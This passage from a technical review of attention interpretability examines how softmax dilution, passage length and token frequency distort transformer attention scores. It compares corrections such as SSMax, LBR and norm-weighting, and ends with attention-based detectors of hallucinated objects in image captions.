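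Nakanishi tested SSMax on models with 162 million parameters that had to find a seven-digit number in a long text. The ordinary model failed on all but short texts, while the SSMax model was still fairly accurate at ten times the training length. In one text of 8,000 tokens, even the ordinary model's best head gave the number almost no attention. But Nakanishi also greatly changed the positional encoding of all the models after training, which hurt the ordinary model even on short texts, so some of the gap may come from this change and not from dilution. In a separate test in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), SSMax helped with almost every positional encoding, which makes dilution a more likely cause.

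Replacing the softmax with SSMax in an already trained model helped it find the number more often, but much less often than a model trained with SSMax from the start, and made it worse at predicting short texts. A gentler change can work better. Hu and colleagues left attention unchanged for the first 8,192 positions and then gradually increased the scores, by about 21% at 64,000 tokens. Without retraining, this halved the rise in entropy and raised the success rate at finding a single fact in 64,000 tokens from 1% to 100%. On a harder task, which required following a chain of variables, the success rate rose only from 0% to 21%.

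The multiplier can depend on the query as well as on length. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a theoretical result that attention needs a factor of log n to stay sharp, and describes a method that uses small networks to set the sharpness according to the query.

With 10,000 documents, SSMax raised BlockSearch's share of correct answers from 0.2% to about 17%, although the right document's attention mass in layer 19 rose only from 0.0018 to 0.019. Gollapudi and colleagues also tried adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which acts as an artificial sink, but this gave only 2.5% correct answers. Such a constant lowers all the weights in a row by the same factor, so the right document gains no weight relative to the others.

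### Long passages collect more attention

Dilution affects every passage in a text, but accumulation favours long passages when someone scores each passage by summing its token weights. Such scoring is still common. For example, *Tokengeist* (2026), a tool for tracing which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, sums the attention over each source's tokens.

The main alternatives are the mean over all tokens in the passage and the top-k mean, which averages only the k highest weights. Each can fail. Take a short passage of 5 tokens and a long one of 50, with invented weights for three situations:

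1. The short passage contains the answer in two tokens with weights of 0.03, and its other tokens have 0.002. The long passage is irrelevant, with 0.002 on every token.
2. The long passage contains the answer in two tokens with weights of 0.03, and its other tokens have 0.002. The short passage is only loosely related, with 0.004 on every token.
3. The whole long passage is relevant, with 0.006 on every token. The short passage is irrelevant but contains two sinks with 0.02 each, and its other tokens have 0.002.

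| Situation | Relevant passage | Sum (short / long) | Mean (short / long) | Top-2 mean (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0.066 / 0.100 (wrong) | 0.0132 / 0.0020 | 0.030 / 0.002 |
| 2 | Long | 0.020 / 0.156 | 0.0040 / 0.0031 (wrong) | 0.004 / 0.030 |
| 3 | Long | 0.046 / 0.300 | 0.0092 / 0.0060 (wrong) | 0.020 / 0.006 (wrong) |

The sum favours long passages, while the mean lowers a long passage's score for every sentence that isn't needed. The top-k mean avoids both problems when a few words contain the answer, but it ignores evidence spread over many words, and sinks easily distort it. It also keeps some length bias, because a long passage is more likely to contain a high weight by chance. If each token has a 1% chance of an unusually high weight, a passage of 5 tokens has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a passage of 50 tokens has a 39% chance.

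*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging the 5 to 10 highest attention weights identified influential passages better than averaging all of them. However, it split the text into 100-word passages, so the result shows that this top-k mean filters out uninformative tokens, but not that it corrects for length.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, tested the length bias of summed attention. They selected more than 4,000 search examples in which the right document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one, and counted how often the right document got the higher score. They used Chen and colleagues' re-ranking method, which sums attention over all heads, with and without its "N/A" baseline. They also tested using only eight heads, chosen because they separated relevant from irrelevant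 documents well on other data.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 27% | 31% |
| All heads, minus "N/A" scores | 57% | 59% |
| Eight selected heads | 56% | 58% |
| Eight selected heads, minus "N/A" scores | 72% | 69% |

When attention was summed over all heads, the long irrelevant document scored higher about 70% of the time. Subtracting the "N/A" scores helps because a long document receives extra attention whatever the query is. Selecting heads helped about as much, and Tran and colleagues suggest that it removes heads whose attention reflects length more than relevance. The remaining errors may not be due to length, since a method with no length bias would also get some of these comparisons wrong.

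### Learning a correction for length

Summing attention over a passage's tokens makes no correction for length, and averaging it is correct only if attention mass grows in exact proportion to length. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, instead let the model learn how strong the correction should be. They study recommender systems in which a language model reads the titles of products a user has chosen and generates the title of the next one. They found that a title's attention mass rose roughly linearly with its number of tokens.

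Their method, length bias reduction (LBR), adds an offset to the attention score of every token in a title of length l:

$$\delta(l)=-\log g(l),\qquad g(l)=al+b$$

Subtracting log g(l) from the score divides the token's weight by g(l) before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The model learns a and b along with its other parameters. Tokens outside the titles, such as instructions, get the offset for a title of average length.

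Suppose a history contains one title with 2 tokens and another with 8, and all tokens have the same score. Without an offset, the titles get 0.2 and 0.8 of the attention. With g(l) = l, the short title's tokens count for 1/2 each and the long title's for 1/8 each, so both titles get 0.5. With g(l) = 0.5l + 1, the divisors are 2 and 5, and the titles get 0.38 and 0.62. A larger b relative to a preserves more of the long title's advantage.

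Li and colleagues show that the offset makes a title's expected attention mass approximately independent of its length under two assumptions. First, before the offset, the sum of the exponentiated scores of a title's tokens must grow on average in proportion to g(l). Second, the total of these sums over all titles must vary little from one history to another, which is more plausible with many titles than with the ten or so in their experiments. Training does not force g to match the real trend, because the model learns a and b only by predicting the next product. The attention mass still became nearly independent of title length on all three of their datasets (toys, office products and books).

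Simpler remedies did not help. Cutting or padding every title to four tokens left the quality of the top five recommendations unchanged for toys and nearly halved it for office products. Replacing titles with fixed-length codes reduced quality by about 70% in both categories.

LBR also includes a separate correction for the model's output. A title's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long titles tend to score lower. LBR gives more weight to tokens where the catalogue allows many continuations, and divides the title's score by the total of these weights instead of the number of tokens. The ablation measures each part's contribution using NDCG@5, which is higher when the product the user chose is nearer the top of five recommendations.

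| | Toys | Office | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 0.0195 | 0.0224 | 0.0098 |
| Output correction only | 0.0192 | 0.0218 | 0.0093 |
| Attention correction only | 0.0130 | 0.0124 | 0.0073 |
| Neither | 0.0123 | 0.0105 | 0.0062 |

The output correction produced most of the improvement. On its own, it raised the score by 50% to 108%, and adding the attention correction raised it by another 2% to 5%. The attention correction alone raised the score by 6% to 18%. Making attention independent of length therefore helped on all three datasets, but much less than one might expect from the nearly flat attention curves.

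The same idea could correct explanations of an already trained model, by fitting g to its attention on many texts and dividing each passage's attention mass by g(l). In the example with 5 and 50 tokens, a trend of g(l) = 0.02 + 0.004l gives predicted sums of 0.04 and 0.22. Dividing by these predictions puts the relevant passage first in all three situations, but I chose the trend to suit the example. With real texts, the fitted trend may include relevance as well as bias, because long passages often contain more information.

 

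Li and colleagues also removed one title at a time from the history and measured how much the recommendation changed. Removing longer titles had a larger effect, so the extra attention on them reflected a real influence on the output. For a model trained without the offset, the plain sum therefore better indicates how much a passage mattered. Dividing by g(l) shows instead whether the passage received more attention than others of its length.

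## How does token frequency distort attention, and what corrects it?

Commas, full stops and separator tokens often get more attention than their content seems to justify. In a test of recurrent classifiers, *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. In Amazon reviews, the figures were 10.5% and 34.0%. These marks are among the most common tokens in any text, so their frequency may explain the extra attention. Frequency here means how common a token is in the training data, not how often it recurs within one text.

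The pattern is less regular for ordinary words. *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (2022) compared the attention that BERT's classification token gives each word with a measure of the word's rarity. In the last layer of the pre-trained model, most heads gave more attention to common tokens, and no head's correlation with rarity exceeded 0.078. After fine-tuning, the correlation reached 0.531 in one head but fell from −0.343 to −0.550 in another. Heads in the same layer can therefore have opposite frequency biases.

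### A high weight on a short vector

The usual explanation for why punctuation can get so much attention and have so little effect comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A head adds up the weighted values and then multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Multiplying each value by the matrix before adding gives the same result, so the output for token i is a sum with one vector per attended token:

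$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here α is the attention weight, x is a token's vector as it enters the layer, and f(x) is the vector the head passes on. The contribution of token j has the length

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Norm-weighted attention multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its vector. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.30 and a vector of length 0.2, while "refund" has a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 1.5. Raw attention scores "the" three times as high as "refund", but after norm-weighting, "refund" scores two and a half times as high as "the" (0.15 versus 0.06).

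Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia extracts. The special tokens and punctuation had very high weights, as earlier studies had found, but their contributions were generally small. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector.

| Token | Correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
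| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

So the separator's vector tends to be shortest where its attention weight is highest. This suggests that BERT's heads attend to the separator to keep their output small, as the Gemma head does with the start token.

Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words from most to least common. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between rank and length), but rank had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly by passing on shorter vectors. Without special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so rarer words got slightly more attention among ordinary words. A particular head could still give "the" three times the weight of "refund", but that is not typical of BERT as a whole.

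These 2020 results cover BERT and a small translation model. The first token in much larger text-generating models also combines a high attention weight with a short value vector, but the deep-layer sinks in DINOv2 do not. Norm-weighting handles both cases better than deleting every sink, because it lowers a token's score only if its value vector is short.

Norm-weighting still describes only one step in a layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended the analysis to the residual connection and layer normalisation in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They found that mixing tokens through attention affects the resulting vectors less than researchers had assumed. A token can therefore have the largest norm-weighted score in its row and still change the receiving token very little.

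Adding lengths across heads also ignores cancellation. If one head passes on (0.3, 0) from a comma and another passes on (−0.3, 0), the two lengths add up to 0.6, but the comma's total contribution is zero. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore combine heads by adding a token's vectors first and then measuring the length of the sum.

### How frequency gets into the weights

BERT seems to record token frequency partly in a few unusually large vector entries. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two such entries among the 768 in BERT-base. The size of these two entries correlated much more strongly with a token's frequency in the training data than the size of random entries. Puccetti and colleagues then removed the two entries by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. In their example, this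 removed the vertical bars from the attention maps, which mark tokens that nearly all others attend to, often separators and punctuation.

Across 1,500 texts, tokens with large values in these entries also tended to receive more attention, although the correlation was negative in some of the first and last layers. Removing the entries also reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random entries made no difference.

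Puccetti and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller BERT to test whether token frequency causes the large entries. In the ordinary version, removing the entry whose removal did the most harm lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. In a version trained on text with many common tokens replaced by random rare ones, the largest drop was from 76.8% to 74.4%. This suggests that the uneven frequencies of natural text help to create the entries. However, the altered text also produced a worse model, and the comparison measured accuracy, not attention. In the third version, trained on text with about a tenth as many separators, accuracy fell even further, from 79.2% to 47.4%, so an abundance of separators is unlikely to be the main cause.

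In the first layer of GPT-2, the bias can run the other way. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split each attention score into six terms using only the model's parameters, without running it on any text. One of them is the query-bias term described earlier, here for a token's content instead of its position:

$$T_j=\frac{b\,e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

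The vector e is the token's embedding, its learned starting vector. The vector b combines the head's query bias with its key matrix, and σ is the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides. T had a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency in one head and −0.31 in another, so both heads tend to favour rare tokens whatever the query is. GPT-2 divides all scores by 8 before the softmax, so if T is 8 higher for one token than for another and the other terms are equal, the first token gets about 2.7 times the weight.

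Rare tokens have embeddings with higher variance (the correlation with frequency is −0.63), but LayerNorm divides each embedding by its standard deviation σ, which makes them all almost equally long. Kamoda and colleagues could still recover frequency information from the normalised embeddings, so these must differ in direction. A head's matrices can turn a difference in direction back into a difference in score or length. Consistent with this, the vectors entering a layer in BERT typically vary in length by 12% around the average, and the vectors a head passes on vary by 22%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the head's matrices.

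The GPT-2 formula gives a ready-made estimate of a head's preference for each token, but only in the first layer and only in models with a query bias, which Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack. Their heads may still favour certain tokens, but that preference has to be measured on actual texts.

### When punctuation carries content

A comma with a short vector contributes little, but punctuation can also hold a lot of information about the text before it. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best with punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst with nouns.

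Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed such tokens from the input and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on BABILong, where the model must find facts scattered through a long text. Stop words are very common words such as "the", "and" and "in".

| Text given to Llama-3-8B | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Without articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Without punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
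| Without stop words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Without tokens that GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3% | 36.0% |

These drops show that the model does worse without the tokens, but not that it uses them to store context. Removing them also makes the text ungrammatical and unlike the training data, and words like "in" and "and" can affect the meaning. Removing an equal number of other words would have been a useful comparison.

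Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, left the text intact and changed the vectors inside the model. They gave three models questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as whether Harry is round if Harry is tall and tall people are round. After a given layer, they zeroed either the vectors of all full stops and question marks or those of all other tokens. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model needed the punctuation and could answer from it alone. The same was true of 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma. Part of the GPT-2 result is unsurprising, because the question mark ends the prompt and models of this kind normally produce their answer from the last position.

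A second experiment avoids that problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector of the first full stop with one from a different text, then asked the model about that text's first sentence. DeepSeek's answer matched the other text about 60% of the time when they made the swap at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap hardly changed Gemma's answers. In some models, then, a full stop carries part of its sentence's content to later tokens, which a correction that discounts all punctuation would hide.

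### Three corrections and the word "not"

The simplest correction is to leave common words out of the explanation. *Attention Word Embedding* (2020) does this for a model that predicts a missing word from its neighbours, in which "for", "and" and "the" had high attention weights. Among the remaining words, attention appeared to favour informative ones. Leaving out common words makes the explanation more plausible, but it assumes that they did not affect the prediction.

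The table lists three less drastic corrections. In it, t is the token's type (its vocabulary entry), N is the number of documents in a collection, and n is the number of those documents that contain t.

| Correction | Score of token j |
|---|---|
| Norm-weighting | $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$ |
| Inverse document frequency | $\alpha_{ij}\,\log(N/n_t)$ |
| Token-type baseline | $\alpha_{ij}-\bar{\alpha}_t$ |

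Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a common way to weight words in text processing. It gives a word that appears in every document a weight of log 1 = 0. *An Improved System for Sentence-level Novelty Detection in Textual Streams* (2016) uses IDF to recognise sentences that contain new information. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes similar weights for averaging word vectors into a sentence vector, and notes that removing the most frequent tokens makes BERT much better at judging sentence similarity. This supports using IDF to compare sentences, which is a different task from explaining a prediction.

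The token-type baseline subtracts ᾱ, the average attention that tokens of type t receive across many texts. For a single head, the algebra again favours dividing by the average, and the position prior of Ren and colleagues could in principle take the token's type into account as well. The practical difficulty is that GPT-2 has 50,257 token types, many of them rare, so some averages would rest on only a handful of examples. Separate averages for every position would make this far worse. (Chen and colleagues' "N/A" query removes some of the attention to punctuation without needing a corpus.)

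All three corrections can be tried on the message "I did not get the refund". The numbers in the upper half of the table are invented, and the logarithm is natural.

| | "the" | "refund" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Length of the vector passed on | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Documents containing the word | 99% | 1% | 60% |
| Average weight across a corpus | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
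| **Norm-weighted score** | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| **IDF-weighted score** | 0.003 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| **Weight minus type average** | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

All three corrections rank "refund" first, but they disagree about "not", the word that makes the text a complaint. Norm-weighting gives "not" a score close to that of "refund". IDF gives it less than a seventh of the score of "refund", only because "not" is common. Subtracting the baseline gives it the same score as "the", because "not" usually gets a lot of attention. If it gets that attention because it usually matters, the subtraction removes real evidence.

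Norm-weighting does better here only because the example gives "not" a long vector. Kobayashi and colleagues report no separate figure for "not", and since common words generally have shorter vectors in BERT, its real length might be much shorter. With a length of 0.3, the score of "not" would be 0.036, below that of "the". The advantage of norm-weighting is that the length depends on the head and the context, so "not" can have a long vector in one sentence and a short one in another, whereas IDF multiplies every occurrence of a word by the same number.

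Even an accurate vector length can understate the importance of "not", because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. A short vector in a direction they are sensitive to can change a prediction that a long vector in another direction might not affect.

Some heads also already favour rare words, as some did after fine-tuning and as the two GPT-2 heads do. Multiplying their weights by IDF would count rarity twice, so it makes sense to measure each head's frequency bias before correcting it, and to leave some heads uncorrected.

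### What happens in tests

Kobayashi and colleagues tested norm-weighting on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with human alignments. In the setting that worked best, norm-weighting reduced the average error rate across layers from 68.5% to 60.4%, and the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two dedicated word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Much of the gain came from the end-of-sentence token, which had high weights but short vectors. The test shows that norm-weighted scores are plausible, in that they match what a bilingual reader would expect, but it does not show which German words the model relied on.

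A direct comparison of raw and norm-weighted attention comes from Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*. Their detector marks the unsupported parts of an answer. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, reads the source text and the answer. For each token of the answer, the detector computes three features per head:

- the average attention the token receives from the answer's tokens
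- how evenly that attention is spread over the tokens that give it
- how evenly the token spreads its own attention

This gives 3,072 numbers per token for Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Before computing the average, Ogasa and Arase multiply each weight by the number of tokens its query can see. This removes the counting bias of the causal mask, so every token scores exactly 1 under uniform attention. A small transformer learns to label each token from these features, and a final layer takes the neighbouring labels into account.

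Ogasa and Arase trained the same type of classifier once on raw weights and once on norm-weighted ones. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators marked unsupported passages. The table gives token-level F1 scores in percent.

| Task | Llama, raw | Llama, norm-weighted | Qwen, raw | Qwen, norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
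| Business descriptions written from data | 55.3 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| News summaries | 42.7 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 39.9 |

Raw attention scored higher in four of the six comparisons, and no difference exceeded two points. The scores come without a measure of variation between training runs, so these gaps may be noise. With only the average-attention feature, Llama's score on question answering was 54.6 for raw weights and 45.9 for norm-weighted ones. But the precision and recall listed for the raw weights imply an F1 of 50.4, so the true gap is probably smaller.

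This is decent evidence that norm-weighting does not reliably improve a detector, but it is weaker evidence about explanations. A trained classifier can learn to ignore a head that mostly attends to commas, whereas someone reading a heat map cannot. High attention to an idle token may even help a detector if it indicates that nothing in the text was relevant to that head, and norm-weighting would remove that signal.

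For explanations, the closest thing to a test of faithfulness is the work of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score s. Their classifiers multiply each word's contribution by this score as well as by its attention weight:

$$c=\sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i}$$

Here h is the word's vector after the encoder, and c is the vector the model uses to make its prediction. Like IDF, the score is the same in every context, but the model learns it from the task. A sentiment classifier could therefore give "not" a high score even though the word is common.

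Chrysostomou and Aletras removed the top-ranked word from each text and counted how often the prediction changed. They averaged the results over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. The table compares ordinary models with those using the simplest version of the learned score, for two attention formulas.

| Ranking | Additive attention: without / with score | Dot-product attention: without / with score |
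|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% / 7.3% | 5.4% / 4.3% |
| Attention weight times gradient | 11.7% / 14.0% | 8.2% / 11.8% |

With the learned score, plain attention became worse at identifying the most important word, while attention times gradient became better. This is probably because the gradient with respect to an attention weight contains the score s. In such a model, part of a word's importance has moved from the weight into the score, so ranking words by weight alone misses it.

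The experiment does not test a frequency correction, because s reflects whatever helps with the task, and adding s means training a new model. No published study appears to test how correcting for token frequency alone affects faithfulness. Such a study would have to compare raw and corrected rankings for the same trained model. It would also have to report results for common words separately, since an average over all words could hide the loss of a few decisive ones like "not".

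Replacing attention with another attribution method might not avoid the problem. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops, with random labels. Since nothing in the input predicts the label, an unbiased method should pick each type of token and each position as the most important equally often. All six methods they tested, including SHAP, LIME and several gradient-based methods, deviated consistently from chance. On ModernBERT, for example, integrated gradients picked full stops more often than commas, while plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text.

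Some of these preferences may come from the trained models rather than the methods, since a model can react to full stops even when they predict nothing. Kamp and colleagues did not include attention weights among the six methods, but the same meaningless texts could provide a token-type baseline for attention weights. Unlike an average over ordinary texts, this baseline would leave out the importance that a word like "not" usually has.

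## Do attention-based error detectors read evidence or word position?

Image captions are a convenient test for error detectors because anyone can check whether an object named in a caption is in the picture. Vision-language models often name objects that are not there, and a popular explanation is that they attend too little to the image when they do this. If so, low attention to the image would be a good warning sign. But attention to the image also depends on how long the caption already is, so a detector built on it may partly measure word position.

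### Less attention to objects that are not there

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset that lists which of 80 common kinds of object each photograph contains. The captions had 4,397 mentions of objects in the photograph (true objects) and 1,842 mentions of objects that were not in it (false objects).

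For each mention, they took the attention mass on the image at the step where the model generated the object's name. They averaged it over the H heads of each layer and added up layers 5 to 18. The result is the summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR:

$$\mathrm{SVAR}=\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}}A^{(\ell,h)}_{i}$$

The score averaged 1.70 for true objects and 1.25 for false ones, or about 12% and 9% of the attention in each layer. It was also higher for true objects in three other models. As a detector, the score had an AUROC of about 0.74, compared with 0.902 for a small neural network that received each head's attention mass separately.

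Jiang and colleagues concluded that too little visual information reaches the object's token in these layers. To correct this, they raised the attention scores of the image tokens, and the share of captions with a false object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%. This drop is weaker evidence that low attention causes the errors than it seems, because such interventions also change captions in other ways. *HaloProbe* reports that an attention intervention on LLaVA-1.5 increased repeated pairs of tokens in captions by 64% and more than doubled the length of the longest repeated stretch. A repetitive caption names fewer new objects, so it has fewer chances to name a false one.

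Jiang and colleagues also plotted where in the captions true and false objects occur, but they compared attention over all positions together.

### How pooling reverses the comparison

*HaloProbe* repeated the comparison with the same model and 5,000 COCO images. It averaged attention over the same layers and all heads, but counted only the 20 image patches with the most attention. Attention to the image fell as captions went on, and false objects tended to come later than true ones. False objects received at least as much attention as true ones in most positions, but true objects received more when attention was averaged over all positions.

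This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Invented numbers show how it happens:

| | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share of mentions that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| False objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average attention is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 for true objects and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16 for false objects. False objects get more attention than true ones both early and late. Their average is lower only because most of them come late, when every object gets little attention. If half of each kind came early, the averages would be 0.20 for true objects and 0.22 for false objects.

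With these numbers, a detector that treats low attention as a sign of error has a modest overall AUROC of 0.64, but whenever a true and a false object come from the same part of the caption, it rates the true one as more likely to be an error. A detector that uses only word position, rating later objects as more likely to be errors, does better, with an AUROC of 0.80.

Attention to the image probably falls because the growing caption dilutes it. Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because the fall was steep in the first ten layers and slight in the last ten.

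Comparing objects at the same position could remove a real effect of attention, if false objects come late because attention falls. In that case, objects with unusually low attention for their position should also be false more often, but the averages at single positions show no sign of this.

The evidence for the reversal is still limited. It comes from one model, and attention to the 20 most attended patches is a slightly different measure from SVAR, which counts attention to the whole image.

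### Repeated mentions

Comparing true and false objects at the same word position still doesn't control for repeated mentions. The model attends more to the image when it first names an object than when it repeats one. Captions often repeat true objects, while most false objects appear only once, so true mentions include a larger share of repeats, which lowers their average attention to the image.

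Suppose that late in a caption, first mentions get 0.13 attention and repeats get 0.08, whether the object is true or false. If 40% of the true mentions and 80% of the false ones are first mentions, the averages are 0.10 and 0.12, as in the table. The extra attention on false objects would then come entirely from their being repeated less often.

Of the two confounders, position raises average attention to the image for true objects, while repetition raises it for false ones. When *HaloProbe* compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between true and false objects largely disappeared, although false objects sometimes still received more attention in the last ten layers. Average attention to the image is therefore a poor guide to whether an object is there, and treating high attention as a sign of error would not be much better.

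### How much can position do by itself?

In *HaloProbe*, a detector reached an AUROC of 0.817 using only an object word's position, its number of mentions and whether this mention was the first, with no information from inside the model. SVAR reached about 0.74 in its original study and 0.815 when Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran it on their own LLaVA-1.5 captions in *PAS*. The studies used different images, so the comparison is rough, but SVAR shows no clear advantage over a detector based on position and mentions.

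Hoang-Xuan and colleagues proposed the prelim attention score, which is the total attention to the caption so far, averaged over the heads of the first layer. A high score is supposed to indicate that the model is inferring the next object from its own words instead of from the image. The score's AUROC on the same LLaVA-1.5 captions was 0.842.

Position can bias this score even more, because the caption gets longer at every step. Suppose a head attends uniformly and the input has 576 image tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5, and 24 instruction tokens.

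| Attention mass on | After 20 caption tokens | After 100 caption tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Instructions | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| Caption so far | 0.03 | 0.14 |

If all three numbers changed steadily with position and with nothing else, each would rank objects purely by position, and all three would have the same AUROC. The first layer of LLaVA-1.5 comes close to this, where attention to the start token, the instructions, the image and the caption so far gave AUROCs between 0.831 and 0.842. In MiniGPT-4, the range was 0.853 to 0.857. In Shikra, however, the AUROC was 0.845 for the caption but 0.770 for the image.

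Hoang-Xuan and colleagues correctly attribute the similarity to the softmax, which ties the four numbers together. But position would produce the same similarity, and their main comparison does not include a detector based on position alone.

They also tested dependence on the image more directly by keeping the caption up to the object's name, swapping in other pictures, and measuring how much the model's score for that name fell. Using small falls to detect false objects gave an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5. This is better evidence than attention that the model relies less on the image when it names false objects, because the test changes the image and measures the effect on the output. But the model may rely less on the image for every object late in a caption, so this test also needs a control for position.

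### Balanced training with a restored prior

Position is useful to a detector because objects mentioned late are more often false. But if position is simply added as another input, a classifier may rely on it and neglect the attention patterns, because position is so easy to learn from. *HaloProbe* therefore uses two networks, one for the model's internal signals and one for position and repetition.

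The first network receives 4,102 numbers for each object. Each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads supplies four of them, the mean and the entropy of its 20 highest weights on the image at both the current step and the next. Three more measure the model's confidence in its choice of word, and the last three are the object's position, its number of mentions and whether this mention is the first.

Before training, the method balances the data so that true and false objects count equally in every combination of position and repetition. If a certain position has 900 true and 100 false first mentions, each false one counts nine times. The network then can't use position alone to tell true objects from false ones, but it can still use position to interpret attention, for example by learning that an attention weight of 0.12 is low early in a caption and normal late in one.

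Let x stand for the internal features and e for position and repetition. Because both classes are equally common for every e, Bayes' rule gives the balanced network's output f, its probability that the object is true, as

$$f=\frac{p(x\mid\text{true},e)}{p(x\mid\text{true},e)+p(x\mid\text{false},e)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{true},e)}{p(x\mid\text{false},e)}$$

The ratio on the right expresses how much more likely these internal features are for a true object than for a false one in the same position and with the same repetition. The second network, g, learns from the original, unbalanced data how often objects with a given e are true. This is the prior. Multiplying the two odds gives the probability p that the object is true:

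$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose an object's internal features look somewhat suspicious (f = 0.3). Early in a caption, where 95% of objects are true, p is 0.89 and the object passes. Late in a caption, where only 60% are true, p is 0.39 and the detector flags it as false.

### Where does the signal come from?

The complete HaloProbe detector had an AUROC of 0.935, while Jiang and colleagues reported 0.902 for their network. The 0.033 gap is weak evidence that HaloProbe is better, because the two figures come from different image samples and the AUROC of SVAR alone differed by more than 0.07 between two studies of the same model. The accuracies, 90.0% and 84.5%, are even harder to compare. About 30% of the objects in Jiang and colleagues' data were false, compared with about 15% in the newer data, and a smaller share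 of false objects makes high accuracy easier to reach.

*HaloProbe* also used the detector to improve captions. In one version, GPT-5 deleted the flagged objects from finished captions. In another, the captioning model drafted five continuations at a time and kept the one with the best score. About 52% of the original captions contained a false object. The table shows how removing some of the detector's features changed this share, averaged over three settings, and the AUROC.

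| Features | Captions with a false object | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19.4% | 0.935 |
| No attention to individual heads and layers | 22.0% | 0.828 |
| No position, repetition or first mention | 36.1% | 0.921 |

The two columns give conflicting results. The captions suggest that position and repetition account for most of the detector's performance and attention adds little, but the AUROC suggests that attention matters far more.

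The likely reason is that the caption measure depends on how many objects the detector flags as well as on how well it ranks them. Without position and repetition, the prior is about 0.85 for every object, so the detector flags an object only if f is below 0.15. With the full prior, it flags an object in a late position where 60% of objects are true if f is below 0.4. Without the full prior, the detector therefore flags fewer late objects, and most false objects are late. A detector that flagged everything would score a perfect 0% on this measure, and the ablation does not show how many true objects each version removed. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is the better guide to where the information is.

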